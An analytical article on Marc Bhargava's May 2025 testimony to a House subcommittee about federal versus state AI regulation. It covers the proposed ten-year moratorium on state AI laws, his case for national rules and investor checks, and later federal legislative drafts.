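# Marc Bhargava's May 2025 House testimony on AI regulation and US leadership

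## The hearing, the witness and the proposal in dispute

On 21 May 2025 Marc Bhargava, a managing director at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. He wanted Congress to write one set of national rules, simple enough for a startup to follow, instead of leaving regulation to the states. Speakers at the hearing mostly used "startup" to mean the opposite of "Big Tech", the largest established technology firms.

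The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade of the House Energy and Commerce Committee handles interstate commerce, including consumer protection and data privacy. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chaired it, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois was its senior Democrat. According to the committee's official record, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the session lasted a little under two and a half hours and ended without a vote, as is normal for a hearing.

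A week before the hearing, the full committee had approved a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws, known as the moratorium, and the House was about to vote on it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI Task Force the year before, remarked that the hearing, planned before that approval, had "kind of turned into a debate about the proposed moratorium". The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It was unusual because it would have set aside state rules on AI without replacing them with federal ones.

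### The moratorium as it stood in May 2025

The moratorium appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), directly below a provision giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Both were part of a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of such bills, and The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reported that Republicans might defend the moratorium as necessary to the spending. Obernolte made that case at the hearing, saying it would be "nonsensical" to spend $500 million on AI for the federal government while state laws got in the way of deploying it.

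Brett Guthrie, the full committee's chairman, credited the wording to Obernolte and other members of the task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Democrats tried and failed to remove it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) lists the final vote on that part of the bill as 29 to 24.

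The one-sentence ban would have stopped states, and the cities and counties within them, from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* notes that states could still have passed such laws, but were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. The ban reached well beyond chatbots because the drafters defined "automated decision systems" to include any process built on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that materially influences or replaces a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. That definition seems to cover a formula that ranks prospective tenants for a landlord, even if no one would call it AI.

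Four clauses then described what states could keep enforcing. Two protected laws whose main purpose and effect is to promote AI, for instance by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. Another allowed reasonable fees if they also applied to comparable non-AI systems. The clause that mattered most at the hearing covered substantive requirements, such as rules on design, data handling, documentation or liability. States could impose these on AI only if federal law already did, or if they came from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike.

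As supporters read the proposal, a state could still have enforced a general law on deceptive business practices against a misleading chatbot, just as it could against a misleading website. Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 AI law, which requires disclosures and impact assessments from firms that use AI in high-stakes settings, because that law is aimed at AI. Obernolte told critics who feared for consumer protection to "read the freaking bill" and said that a law that did not specifically target AI would stand. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the R Street Institute took the same view a little more cautiously, writing that the exception "suggests" general laws could still apply.

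The drafters joined the four clauses with "and", so on a literal reading a law would have to satisfy all of them to be exempt, including the two about clearing the way for AI, which an ordinary consumer-protection law does not do. Supporters could answer that such a law does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exemption. That is probably the more natural reading, but a court would have had to settle it. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) that it expected disputes, and probably lawsuits, over "a plethora of state laws". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who also testified on 21 May, had told The Markup that one could reasonably read the exemptions as sparing California's privacy law, but that it would be risky to count on judges agreeing.

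At the hearing, Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, raised a *Washington Post* investigation into the New Orleans police, who had used facial recognition in ways inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce later cited the case as proof that rules already existed, calling it "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue". But the ordinance is, on its face, a city law regulating an AI system, and the moratorium would have stopped cities from enforcing laws of that kind.

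The moratorium's wording changed once more that week. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the day after the hearing. By then, the ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, but exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate later removed the moratorium.

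### Why the parties read it differently

Republicans began with the number of AI bills. In an opening statement delivered on his behalf by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, Guthrie said there had been more than 1,000 across the country since January, with differing definitions, duties, enforcement and scope. Speakers called this a "patchwork". They argued that the moratorium would help small firms most, because a large company can pay lawyers to keep up with fifty sets of rules and a two-founder startup cannot. Obernolte gave the same reason for rejecting the charge that the moratorium was a gift to Big Tech. He also said that nobody wanted it to last the full ten years and that he would like it to last "months, not years", but the text had no provision for ending it early.

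Democrats pointed to laws that states were already enforcing. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, listed some in a statement that Kim Schrier of Washington read: duties to disclose the use of AI, limits on deepfakes in elections, and protections for people whom an automated system denies healthcare, housing or a job. Congress had no national bill ready to replace them. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts called the moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used much the same language in an article entered into the hearing record.

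The two sides partly agreed on the goal. Trahan said that a patchwork of state laws "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", and Pallone's statement called for strong federal legislation. They disagreed about what should come first, and both sides cited Congress's failure to pass a national privacy law. Obernolte blamed the states, which he said had legislated early, grown attached to their own frameworks and then fought any federal standard that would override them. He wanted to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. Trahan blamed lobbying by Big Tech and the Republican leaders who, she said, gave in to it. If she was right, a moratorium would remove state protections without removing the obstacle to federal legislation.

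### Bhargava and General Catalyst

Bhargava was an investor who had earlier started a company that helped institutional investors put money into digital assets. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, later bought it. He told the subcommittee that his company had struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to work through the rules state by state. His account is first-hand evidence of how differing state laws can burden a small company, though it comes from finance rather than AI.

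At General Catalyst he co-led what the firm calls its "creation" strategy, which covers starting new companies and transforming existing ones. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava* (2025), adds "AI enabled roll ups" to the description. A roll-up is the purchase of several businesses in one trade to combine them, here with AI taking over part of the work. The firm therefore stood to gain both from companies that build AI and from the spread of AI through ordinary service businesses.

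General Catalyst had a direct financial interest in the hearing's subject. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and profits when they grow, so a rule that raises their costs or delays their products lowers its returns. General Catalyst had backed more than 800 companies over 25 years, including Airbnb, Stripe and the defence company Anduril. In his answers, Bhargava named three AI developers the firm had invested in: Anthropic, one of the leading American laboratories; Mistral, which he called Europe's leading AI company; and Hippocratic AI, which makes software for nurses and had people in the audience that day. The firm's policy arm, the General Catalyst Institute, launched in 2024, sent the White House its views on AI regulation and lists Bhargava's testimony among its activities.

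Bhargava was open about whom he spoke for. His claims about what startups need are those of an interested party, though that does not make them wrong. His interest is also relevant to how he used the word "startup". He counted OpenAI and Anthropic among the startups that had put the United States ahead, while members pictured two people in a garage. Kak rejected the contrast between startups and Big Tech, arguing that newer AI firms depend on the largest companies to survive because those companies control the resources needed to build AI.

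Three other witnesses testified with Bhargava. Heather, who ran the Chamber of Commerce's work on foreign regulation, spoke mainly against the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and supported the moratorium when Obernolte asked. Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, a research and advocacy organisation critical of the industry, opposed the moratorium and described state laws as a floor on which Congress should build. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, a free-market think tank, argued for the moratorium. Obernolte described Bhargava as "supportive but with some caveats", though neither Bhargava's written statement nor his oral one mentions the moratorium.

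### The statement and the questions

The written statement is under a thousand words, and much of it is introduction. After presenting himself and his firm, Bhargava wrote that investors are responsible for the safety of the technologies they fund, and that the United States should lead in setting global norms for AI as its race with China intensifies. He warned that "inflexible or premature regulation" could drive innovation abroad and weaken national security, while a "complete absence of guardrails" could harm society and erode public trust. To avoid both, he preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies.

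He went on to describe General Catalyst's practice of assessing the ethical and operational risks of AI companies before investing, and he warned that overly prescriptive wording in a law can do unintended harm. Regulatory certainty at the federal level, meaning that a company can predict which rules will apply to it and for how long, was in his view the "single-most important variable". His precedent was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he credited with replacing a patchwork of early state internet laws. He closed with four recommendations:

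1. Investors should demand transparency, reduction of bias and ethical standards from a company before its product has found a market.
2. Developers should adopt model cards, algorithmic audits and red-teaming early, as industry best practice. (These are, in turn, a short standard document about a model, a structured check of a system, and a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave.)
3. Industry, academia and civil society should create standards and test systems together with government.
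4. Government should support the field through sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), pilot programmes and public research funding.

The oral statement follows the written one almost line by line. Bhargava dropped the mention of roll-ups and softened a claim that the American approach "will always outpace the Chinese" to a belief that it "will win out over China". He does not explain in either version what a national framework should contain, who would enforce it or which state laws it should displace. Most of the detail comes from his answers to members.

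Ten members questioned him, and nine were Republicans. Bilirakis asked how investors check AI companies for risk. Russ Fulcher and Diana Harshbarger asked about competition with China, Guthrie and Russell Fry about European regulation, and Cliff Bentz about how to pay for AI development. Joyce asked for examples from healthcare. Thomas Kean asked how a patchwork of state laws affects founders. Laurel Lee pressed him on whether model cards should be compulsory, and his answers to her were his most specific. Trahan, the only Democrat, challenged the idea that regulation explains Europe's shortage of large technology firms. The seven other Democrats who asked questions questioned only Kak, and Bentz was the only Republican to question her.

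Members did not seriously test much of Bhargava's testimony. Republicans mostly asked him to expand on a view they shared. Nobody asked about his firm's financial interest or asked him outright whether he supported the moratorium. Members could send further questions after the hearing, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record lists his written answers at page 229, but the web edition omits them. His position therefore has to be inferred from the two statements and what he said at the hearing.

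## One federal framework instead of fifty state laws

Bhargava's case for national rules was mainly about cost. He never set it out step by step, but his statement and answers amount to this argument:

1. When states write different AI laws, a company that sells nationwide has to learn and follow each one, and much of that cost is the same whatever the company's size.
2. Large firms can pay it and many startups cannot.
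3. Congress can supply one clear set of rules instead.
4. National rules are therefore better for startups, and for the competition that startups bring.

Bhargava told Diana Harshbarger that Big Tech would cope with state-by-state rules because it has "buildings full of lawyers". Nobody at the hearing disputed that. His argument is weaker on how much state AI laws cost and on whether Congress would replace them with something clearer.

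### What fifty sets of rules cost a startup

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with every state's AI laws costs any company, large or small, $200,000 a year in legal advice, testing and paperwork. A startup with $1 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.02%. Relative to revenue, the startup's burden is a thousand times heavier, and that ratio would be the same if compliance cost more or less than $200,000.

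A large company usually pays more to comply than a small one, because it has more products and data to document, but the example assumes that both pay the same. In 2019, economists working for California's Department of Justice estimated that the state's new privacy law would initially cost about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On these figures, a firm of ten would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm of 5,000 would pay $400. The small firm would still bear a heavier burden, but the difference would be about 12 times per employee, far less than the thousandfold difference in the example.

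Legislators can also impose lighter duties on small firms. Colorado's 2024 AI law exempts many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its impact assessments. Founders still have to find out which states' laws apply to them, but such exemptions help startups without overriding any state law. Bhargava did not discuss why exemptions would not be enough.

Answering Thomas Kean, Bhargava cited as evidence the trouble his digital-asset company had with state-by-state rules. He did not say which rules caused it or what they cost. Financial firms often need a separate licence from each state to serve customers there, whereas state AI laws mostly let a company launch and then impose duties on how it operates. His experience makes the argument plausible for AI, but a single case doesn't show how large the effect is.

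The House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing record contains no better figures. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather for data on what contradictory state laws cost. Heather instead offered an estimate for one part of the EU AI Act. He conceded that he did not know of good data on Colorado's law, because states were not yet enforcing laws of that kind.

Republicans cited more than 1,000 AI bills introduced since January, but most state bills never pass. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Kak said that roughly half of the proposed legislation dealt with deepfakes, which few startups make. A company selling software to hospitals would have far fewer than 1,000 laws to follow, though even a few conflicting ones could be expensive.

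Kak also pointed out that many AI customers are small businesses, which would lose protection against sellers who exaggerate what their products can do. Small developers who build on a large company's model also need information from that company, and disclosure laws can force it to provide some. A state AI law may therefore help one startup while burdening another, but Bhargava considered only the burden.

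John Joyce, a physician, asked whether the existing patchwork of state laws put patients' lives at risk. Bhargava did not say that it did. He said he did not believe the patchwork was preventing deaths or was good for healthcare companies, that states could not keep up with the technology, and that federal regulation would let AI spread faster and "save more lives quickly". This argument about delay holds only if the products work and state laws are the reason patients don't have them, and Bhargava named no medical product that a state law had delayed.

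### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Bhargava cited the 1996 Act as evidence that Congress could supply one clear set of rules. He credited it with replacing early state internet laws, which he said dealt with "privacy and fraud" in his written testimony and "various issues" in his spoken testimony.

The timing is doubtful, because President Clinton signed the Act in February 1996, when the web was only a few years old and few states had passed laws about it. Two of the best-known early state internet laws came later that year: Georgia's, against falsely identifying oneself online, and New York's, against sending indecent material to minors. Federal judges blocked both in 1997 on constitutional grounds, not because of the Act. States already had laws on fraud and computer crime, but the Act did not replace them.

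Most of the Act dealt with telephones, cable and broadcasting. The important part for the internet was Section 230, which Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, brought up at the hearing. It protects websites from liability for most of what their users post and bars states from imposing liability that conflicts with that protection. This supports Bhargava's general point, because it gave a young industry a single federal rule to rely on. But Section 230 mainly relieved companies of legal risk, while Bhargava was asking for a framework that would also put duties on them.

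The analogy fails for privacy. The Act, which Bhargava credited with ending a patchwork of state laws, told telephone companies to protect their customers' records but set no general privacy rules for websites, and Congress has not passed any since. States passed their own privacy laws instead, and members of both parties complained about the resulting patchwork at the hearing.

A closer precedent is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. Dozens of states had passed differing laws on junk e-mail, and Congress overrode most of them with one national law, leaving states free to punish deceptive messages. Businesses got a single rule, but a single rule can be strict or lenient, and this one was weaker than the law California was about to enforce, which would have required companies to get a recipient's consent before sending advertising.

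### What he wanted done about the states

Speakers at the hearing conflated three proposals. Congress could set minimum national rules and leave stricter state laws in force. It could preempt state laws and replace them with national rules. Or it could stop states from enforcing their laws before it had written any national rules, as the moratorium would have done.

Of these options, preemption with a replacement fits Bhargava's argument best. It also fits his statement to Russ Fulcher that Congress should turn the House AI Task Force's report into policy and enact it federally "rather than leaving it to the States". A federal minimum would leave a startup with fifty sets of state rules and add one more. A moratorium would cut compliance costs immediately, but it would also come close to the "complete absence of guardrails" that Bhargava warned against, at least for harms that general laws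 do not cover.

Obernolte described Bhargava as a qualified supporter of the moratorium, and Bhargava did not object. But Obernolte went straight on to question Heather, which left Bhargava no natural opening to reply, so his silence is weak evidence of support.

Obernolte defended the moratorium as a way to get a federal law. He thought it would send a message "that everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table", and would spare Congress another fight with the states like the one over privacy. Trahan argued that it would instead delay a federal law, because Congress would have "another disincentive" to act once companies no longer had state laws to worry about.

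Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, objected that Republicans were freezing state law before they had a federal framework. She cited a letter from 40 state attorneys general defending laws on AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes and algorithms that set rents. Kim Schrier made the same objection, saying, "First pass essential national protections, and then deal with preemption." She added that the technology is moving so fast that three months is a long time and ten years is "an infinity".

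Kak's objection concerned irreversible harms. She described Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. Obernolte and Thierer had answered such concerns by saying general consumer-protection laws would still apply. Kak thought this would leave families with slow, expensive lawsuits after the damage, when the aim should be to keep such products off the market. Thierer could fairly reply that a state can also write a child-safety law covering all technology, but that law would have to regulate a great deal of ordinary software to reach one kind of chatbot.

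### Colorado's law as the hard case

Colorado's 2024 law is the most awkward example for Bhargava's position because he wanted developers to disclose much the same things it requires, including the possible harms of their products. Kak called the law's disclosures "baseline" and said its impact assessments make firms check that their systems work as claimed. Bhargava could therefore object to the law only because a state wrote it or because the state wrote it badly.

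Thierer and Evans argued that Colorado's law was badly written. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and he later asked Congress to override it and endorsed the moratorium. According to Thierer, legislators who went back to study the law could not settle on definitions of "developer", "deployer" or "consequential decision". Kak disputed that the law copied Europe's. She blamed the opposition on Big Tech lobbyists, while Thierer attributed it to small and mid-sized firms. Both groups may well have lobbied against the law.

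Polis's regret is better evidence for the patchwork argument than anything Bhargava offered, because Polis signed the law. Congress would still have to define the same difficult terms. A federal law would give companies one set of definitions to learn, but it would not make them clearer. If Congress chose badly, there would be no state versions to compare with its own.

The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. So for more than two years after Polis signed it, there was no enforcement from which to measure its costs.

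### After the moratorium

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were seeking support for similar language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws deemed unconstitutional. The order also revived the idea of withholding federal money from states with unwelcome laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025).

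The order cited the "patchwork" of state laws as one of its reasons, and the law firm DWT (2025) thought states were certain to challenge any concrete step to carry it out. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. The privacy group EPIC has made that point against every federal attempt at preemption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If anything, the order made planning harder for startups, because the state laws remained in force and founders now also had to guess which ones the federal government would challenge in court.

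The order also sought a federal law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a "uniform Federal policy framework" that would override state AI laws, within limits that an earlier draft had lacked. Six months later, Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued against each other at the hearing where Bhargava testified, released a joint proposal.

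Their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act appeared on 4 June 2026. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most advanced models, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal versions.

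In place of those laws, the heaviest duties would fall on developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to:

- publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage;
- hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance twice a year.

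Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to a federal centre within 15 days, and imminent dangers within 24 hours.

The draft is much closer to what Bhargava asked for than the moratorium was, because it would replace the state laws it preempts with federal rules. But it would help startups less than its similar wording to his testimony suggests. A small company that sells hiring software is mostly subject to laws on the use of AI, which the draft would leave to the states. Much of Colorado's law would probably survive, since its main duties fall on firms that use AI to make decisions about people.

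Few organised groups liked the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the effort but feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, said Congress should reject the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be "an excellent first step".

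On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It sets transparency, audit and reporting duties that vary with a developer's size. The bill's Republican co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That protects small firms from new federal duties, as Bhargava would want, but they must still follow any state laws the bill does not override.

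The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. After Democratic gains in the November midterms, Londono (2026) expected the new members to want stricter rules than the president would sign (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Smith (2026) thought the patchwork of state laws would continue but that a federal standard was possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

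The draft bears on the dispute about incentives. Obernolte had argued that Congress needed a moratorium to get everyone to negotiate, but within about a year he and Trahan were negotiating without one. State laws may have helped by giving companies a reason to want a federal bill and Democrats something to trade for it. But no federal framework had passed by December 2026, so Obernolte could still be right that states would hold on to their own laws.

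### How certain federal rules have been

Obernolte ended his time at the hearing by agreeing with Bhargava about regulatory certainty. He said investors were making billion-dollar decisions and could not have the rules change "every time the winds of political fortune shift". Both men assumed Washington would provide that certainty, but the federal government's conduct in June 2026 is a reason to doubt it.

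At the start of that month Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of General Catalyst's investments, to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. A startup that had built its product on either model would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

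OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted customers and said it did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* noted that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. Without the text, companies cannot predict how the government will apply the rules.

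Bhargava could answer that officials improvised because Congress had not legislated, and that he had asked Congress for a framework. This defence is reasonable, and a published statute would be easier to plan around than an unpublished framework. But the Commerce Department acted under export-control powers that Congress had already given it, and a new law on transparency and audits would not remove those powers unless Congress also limited them.

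## What he would ask of AI developers and of government

In his written statement, Bhargava made four recommendations for good practice and government support, none of which would put a legal duty on companies or investors. He did not describe rules that Congress could pass until members questioned him, and he took those rules from the checks his own firm makes before it invests.

He wrote that investors should demand transparency and less bias before a company reaches "product-market fit", the point at which it has found customers who clearly want what it sells. This timing makes sense because a biased dataset is easier to discard when a company has five people than when it serves 200 hospitals and has contracts and other products that depend on the data.

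Bhargava recommended that developers use model cards, algorithmic audits and red-teaming. A model card, which Google researchers proposed in 2018, records what the developer knows about a model, such as its purpose, its test results and the groups of people it works less well for. An algorithmic audit checks such statements, for example by sending a hiring system matched applications from men and women. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody thought to measure.

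The United States already had a model for the jointly written standards Bhargava wanted. Thierer told Laurel Lee that NIST, the federal standards agency, had done much of the "heavy lifting" on AI risk with companies and outside groups. But NIST's AI standards are voluntary, so a startup can ignore them unless a customer or a law requires them.

### From investment checks to federal disclosures

Bilirakis asked what venture firms and startups were doing about AI's risks. Bhargava answered that General Catalyst makes four checks on every AI company it invests in, wherever the company is based. When Lee later asked about model cards, he offered nearly the same list as the basis for federal rules, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record shows:

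| Subject | What General Catalyst examines | What he suggested companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How the company collects and filters it | How it gathers its data |
| Training systems | The systems in which it trains its models | How it trains them |
| Outputs | How the models hold up under stress tests | How people, and other firms' AI models, have tested them |
| Possible harms | The founder's written account of what could go wrong | The company's own account of "downstream effects" |

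An investor asks these questions in private and can follow up or refuse to invest. A disclosure law would have to influence companies in some other way. Bhargava did not say whether companies would publish their answers or send them to an agency.

Take an invented company of ten people whose software drafts a summary of each patient for the nurse who takes over at a change of shift. It has adapted a leading laboratory's model using 40,000 old summaries. Under his four headings it might write:

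- Training data: Three hospitals supplied the summaries and removed patients' names. None came from a children's ward.
- Training systems: We adapted the laboratory's model in March, and two nurses reviewed the results. We do not know what data the laboratory used.
- Outputs: In 500 test cases of patients with a drug allergy, the software left the allergy out of 4 summaries. Testers twice got it to invent a dose.
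- Possible harms: A hurried nurse may rely on the summary and miss something in the full record. A hospital may use the time saved to give each nurse more patients.

A founder who had already run the tests could write this disclosure in a few days, which supports Bhargava's view that disclosure need not overwhelm a startup. Running the tests would cost far more. The company also can't say much about training, because the laboratory did most of it.

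The allergy result, 4 omissions in 500, is an error rate of 0.8%, so hospitals handing over 1,000 such patients a day would see about eight omissions daily. Disclosure would let them know this before buying, but Bhargava's proposal includes no standard for deciding whether eight is few enough for the company to sell the product.

### How binding he wanted the rules to be

Russ Fulcher summed up Bhargava's view as a preference for guidelines over "burdensome overreach", and Bhargava replied, "Absolutely." Soon afterwards he told Trahan he agreed that "there has to be regulation as well". Lee then asked whether disclosures like model cards should be voluntary, compulsory for certain high-risk uses, or compulsory across the industry. Bhargava said companies should have to make them as long as the requirement was "minimalistic". A few minutes later, he spoke of "guidelines" again in an exchange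 with Thomas Kean.

He made his firmest commitment to a Republican, which suggests he wasn't just telling each member what they wanted to hear. His spoken answers are consistent if he meant that the law should require companies to test and disclose, while guidelines cover the details. They are harder to reconcile with his written statement, because Congress has no need to require something if industry best practice is enough. His answer to Lee is probably the better guide to his view, since she was the only member who made him choose. Even then, he did not say whether he meant high-risk uses or the whole industry.

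Kean had asked how to keep federal policy from going out of date. Bhargava said models change every three to six months, so the rules should require processes, such as disclosing data sources and red-teaming, and not get "too into the weeds". A testing requirement survives a change of model better than a rule about one technique, but the test results go out of date as quickly as the model. If the laboratory replaces its model in June, the nursing company's results from March no longer apply to its product. Bhargava did not say when a company would have to test again, and repeating everything twice a year or more would be a lot of work for ten people.

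He also left enforcement open, naming no agency, deadline or penalty. He had complained that European auditors never replied to some of his firm's companies, and he told Lee that an agency would need people who could discuss what companies sent in. In his statement, Pallone had already asked who would enforce a federal AI law while the Trump administration was firing technical experts and cutting agencies' funding.

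Bhargava said that companies "including startups" should write up the effects of their technology. Small firms would apparently not be exempt, but he did not say whether they would have to provide as much detail as a leading laboratory.

### What states have required since

California answered several of these questions in a law on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish the intended uses and restrictions of each new model, and may do so in a model card. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks and a summary of their findings. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers.

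The nursing company would have no obligations under California's law because it has not built one of those models. But some state disclosure rules do apply to small developers. California's training-data law, which the Great American AI Act draft would displace, has no exemption for small firms that offer generative AI to the public.

California's approach suits Bhargava's concern for startups better than imposing the same duty on every developer would, although it is a state measure rather than a federal one. The federal draft's twice-yearly audits would go well beyond "minimalistic" regulation, but only for large developers.

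### Whether investors can act as a check

Bhargava offered the four checks as evidence that the industry was already dealing with AI's risks. His firm, General Catalyst, had made public commitments before and was a founding partner of Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit that works with startup founders and investors. At least two General Catalyst staff sat in the working group for the non-profit's AI project, according to the Labs' *Overview Responsible AI Coalition*.

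In November 2023 the Labs published voluntary commitments. They cover governance, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing and continuing improvement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance*. Thirty-five investors signed up, Axios reported in *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). General Catalyst was among the first, and its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, chaired the Labs, Carlson told senators in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement* (2023).

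The investors promised only "reasonable efforts" to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments before investing, and to foster responsible practice. A firm could keep that promise and still invest in a company that had failed its tests. Even a Commerce Department official who supported the commitments called them "critical first steps" that could lead to regulation, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023).

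There is little independent evidence on what investors actually do. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), written with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, scored ten large venture firms and two startup accelerators on responsible investment. Nine of the twelve got zero out of 16. The other three were Techstars with 12, Insight Partners with 8 and General Catalyst with 6. General Catalyst earned 3 out of 4 for its public commitment but 1 out of 4 for due diligence, because it was still setting up a process for examining risks such as bias.

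By May 2025 Bhargava was calling that process routine, and it may well have become so. The researchers could score only what firms had made public, and none of the twelve firms answered their letters. But his own word is the main evidence for the four checks. He did not name any company that General Catalyst had turned away because of them, and no member asked him to.

Investors have a commercial reason to care about responsible AI, since hospitals are unlikely to keep buying software that omits patients' allergies. Fehlinger (2026) reports in *Pioneering VC Survey* that 73% of 56 venture investors surveyed thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. In *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, Fehlinger (2025) reports that three quarters of the surveyed institutions that fund venture firms saw the harms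 of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Both surveys come from an institute that promotes responsible technology, and they measure opinions rather than conduct. The institute and its partners released what they called the first practical due-diligence framework for venture investors only in December 2025.

The commercial incentive to prevent harm weakens when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. Suppose a firm invests $5 million in a company whose product then does $50 million of damage to the public. Reputation aside, the firm can lose only its $5 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest of the damage. Kak argued that AI companion companies profit by making users emotionally dependent. If a founder of such a company wrote an honest account of its possible harms, the account would describe how the company makes money, and an investor might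 count that in the company's favor.

Bhargava could reply that investors see companies earlier than regulators do, often before there is a product to regulate, and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. That is a good reason to want investors to look for harms, but not to let their checks replace a regulator's, because investors profit if the product sells.

### Who should write the rules

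Lee asked what policymakers should avoid when designing transparency requirements for young companies. Bhargava said they should work with startups and not write the requirements "in a vacuum". He told Kean he wanted input from startups and experts, with rules "not simply being written by think tanks or politicians". His written statement had given academia and civil society an equal part in creating standards, but his answers mostly left them out.

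Startups know things legislators don't, such as which tests a ten-person company can run, but they also have an interest in running fewer tests. General Catalyst's leaders have said openly that one purpose of the firm's policy institute was to persuade government that "light touch regulation is good" (Washington AI Network, *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja and General Catalyst Institute President Teresa Carlson*, 2024). The institute has also reviewed how well the technical standards under the EU AI Act suit startups. A regulator could learn from such a review what startups can manage, but would have to ask others whether the standards protect anyone.

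The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends that companies involve workers and trade unions when they revise their policies on responsible conduct. For the invented company, that would mean asking nurses, who would be the first to notice if hospitals used the software to give them more patients.

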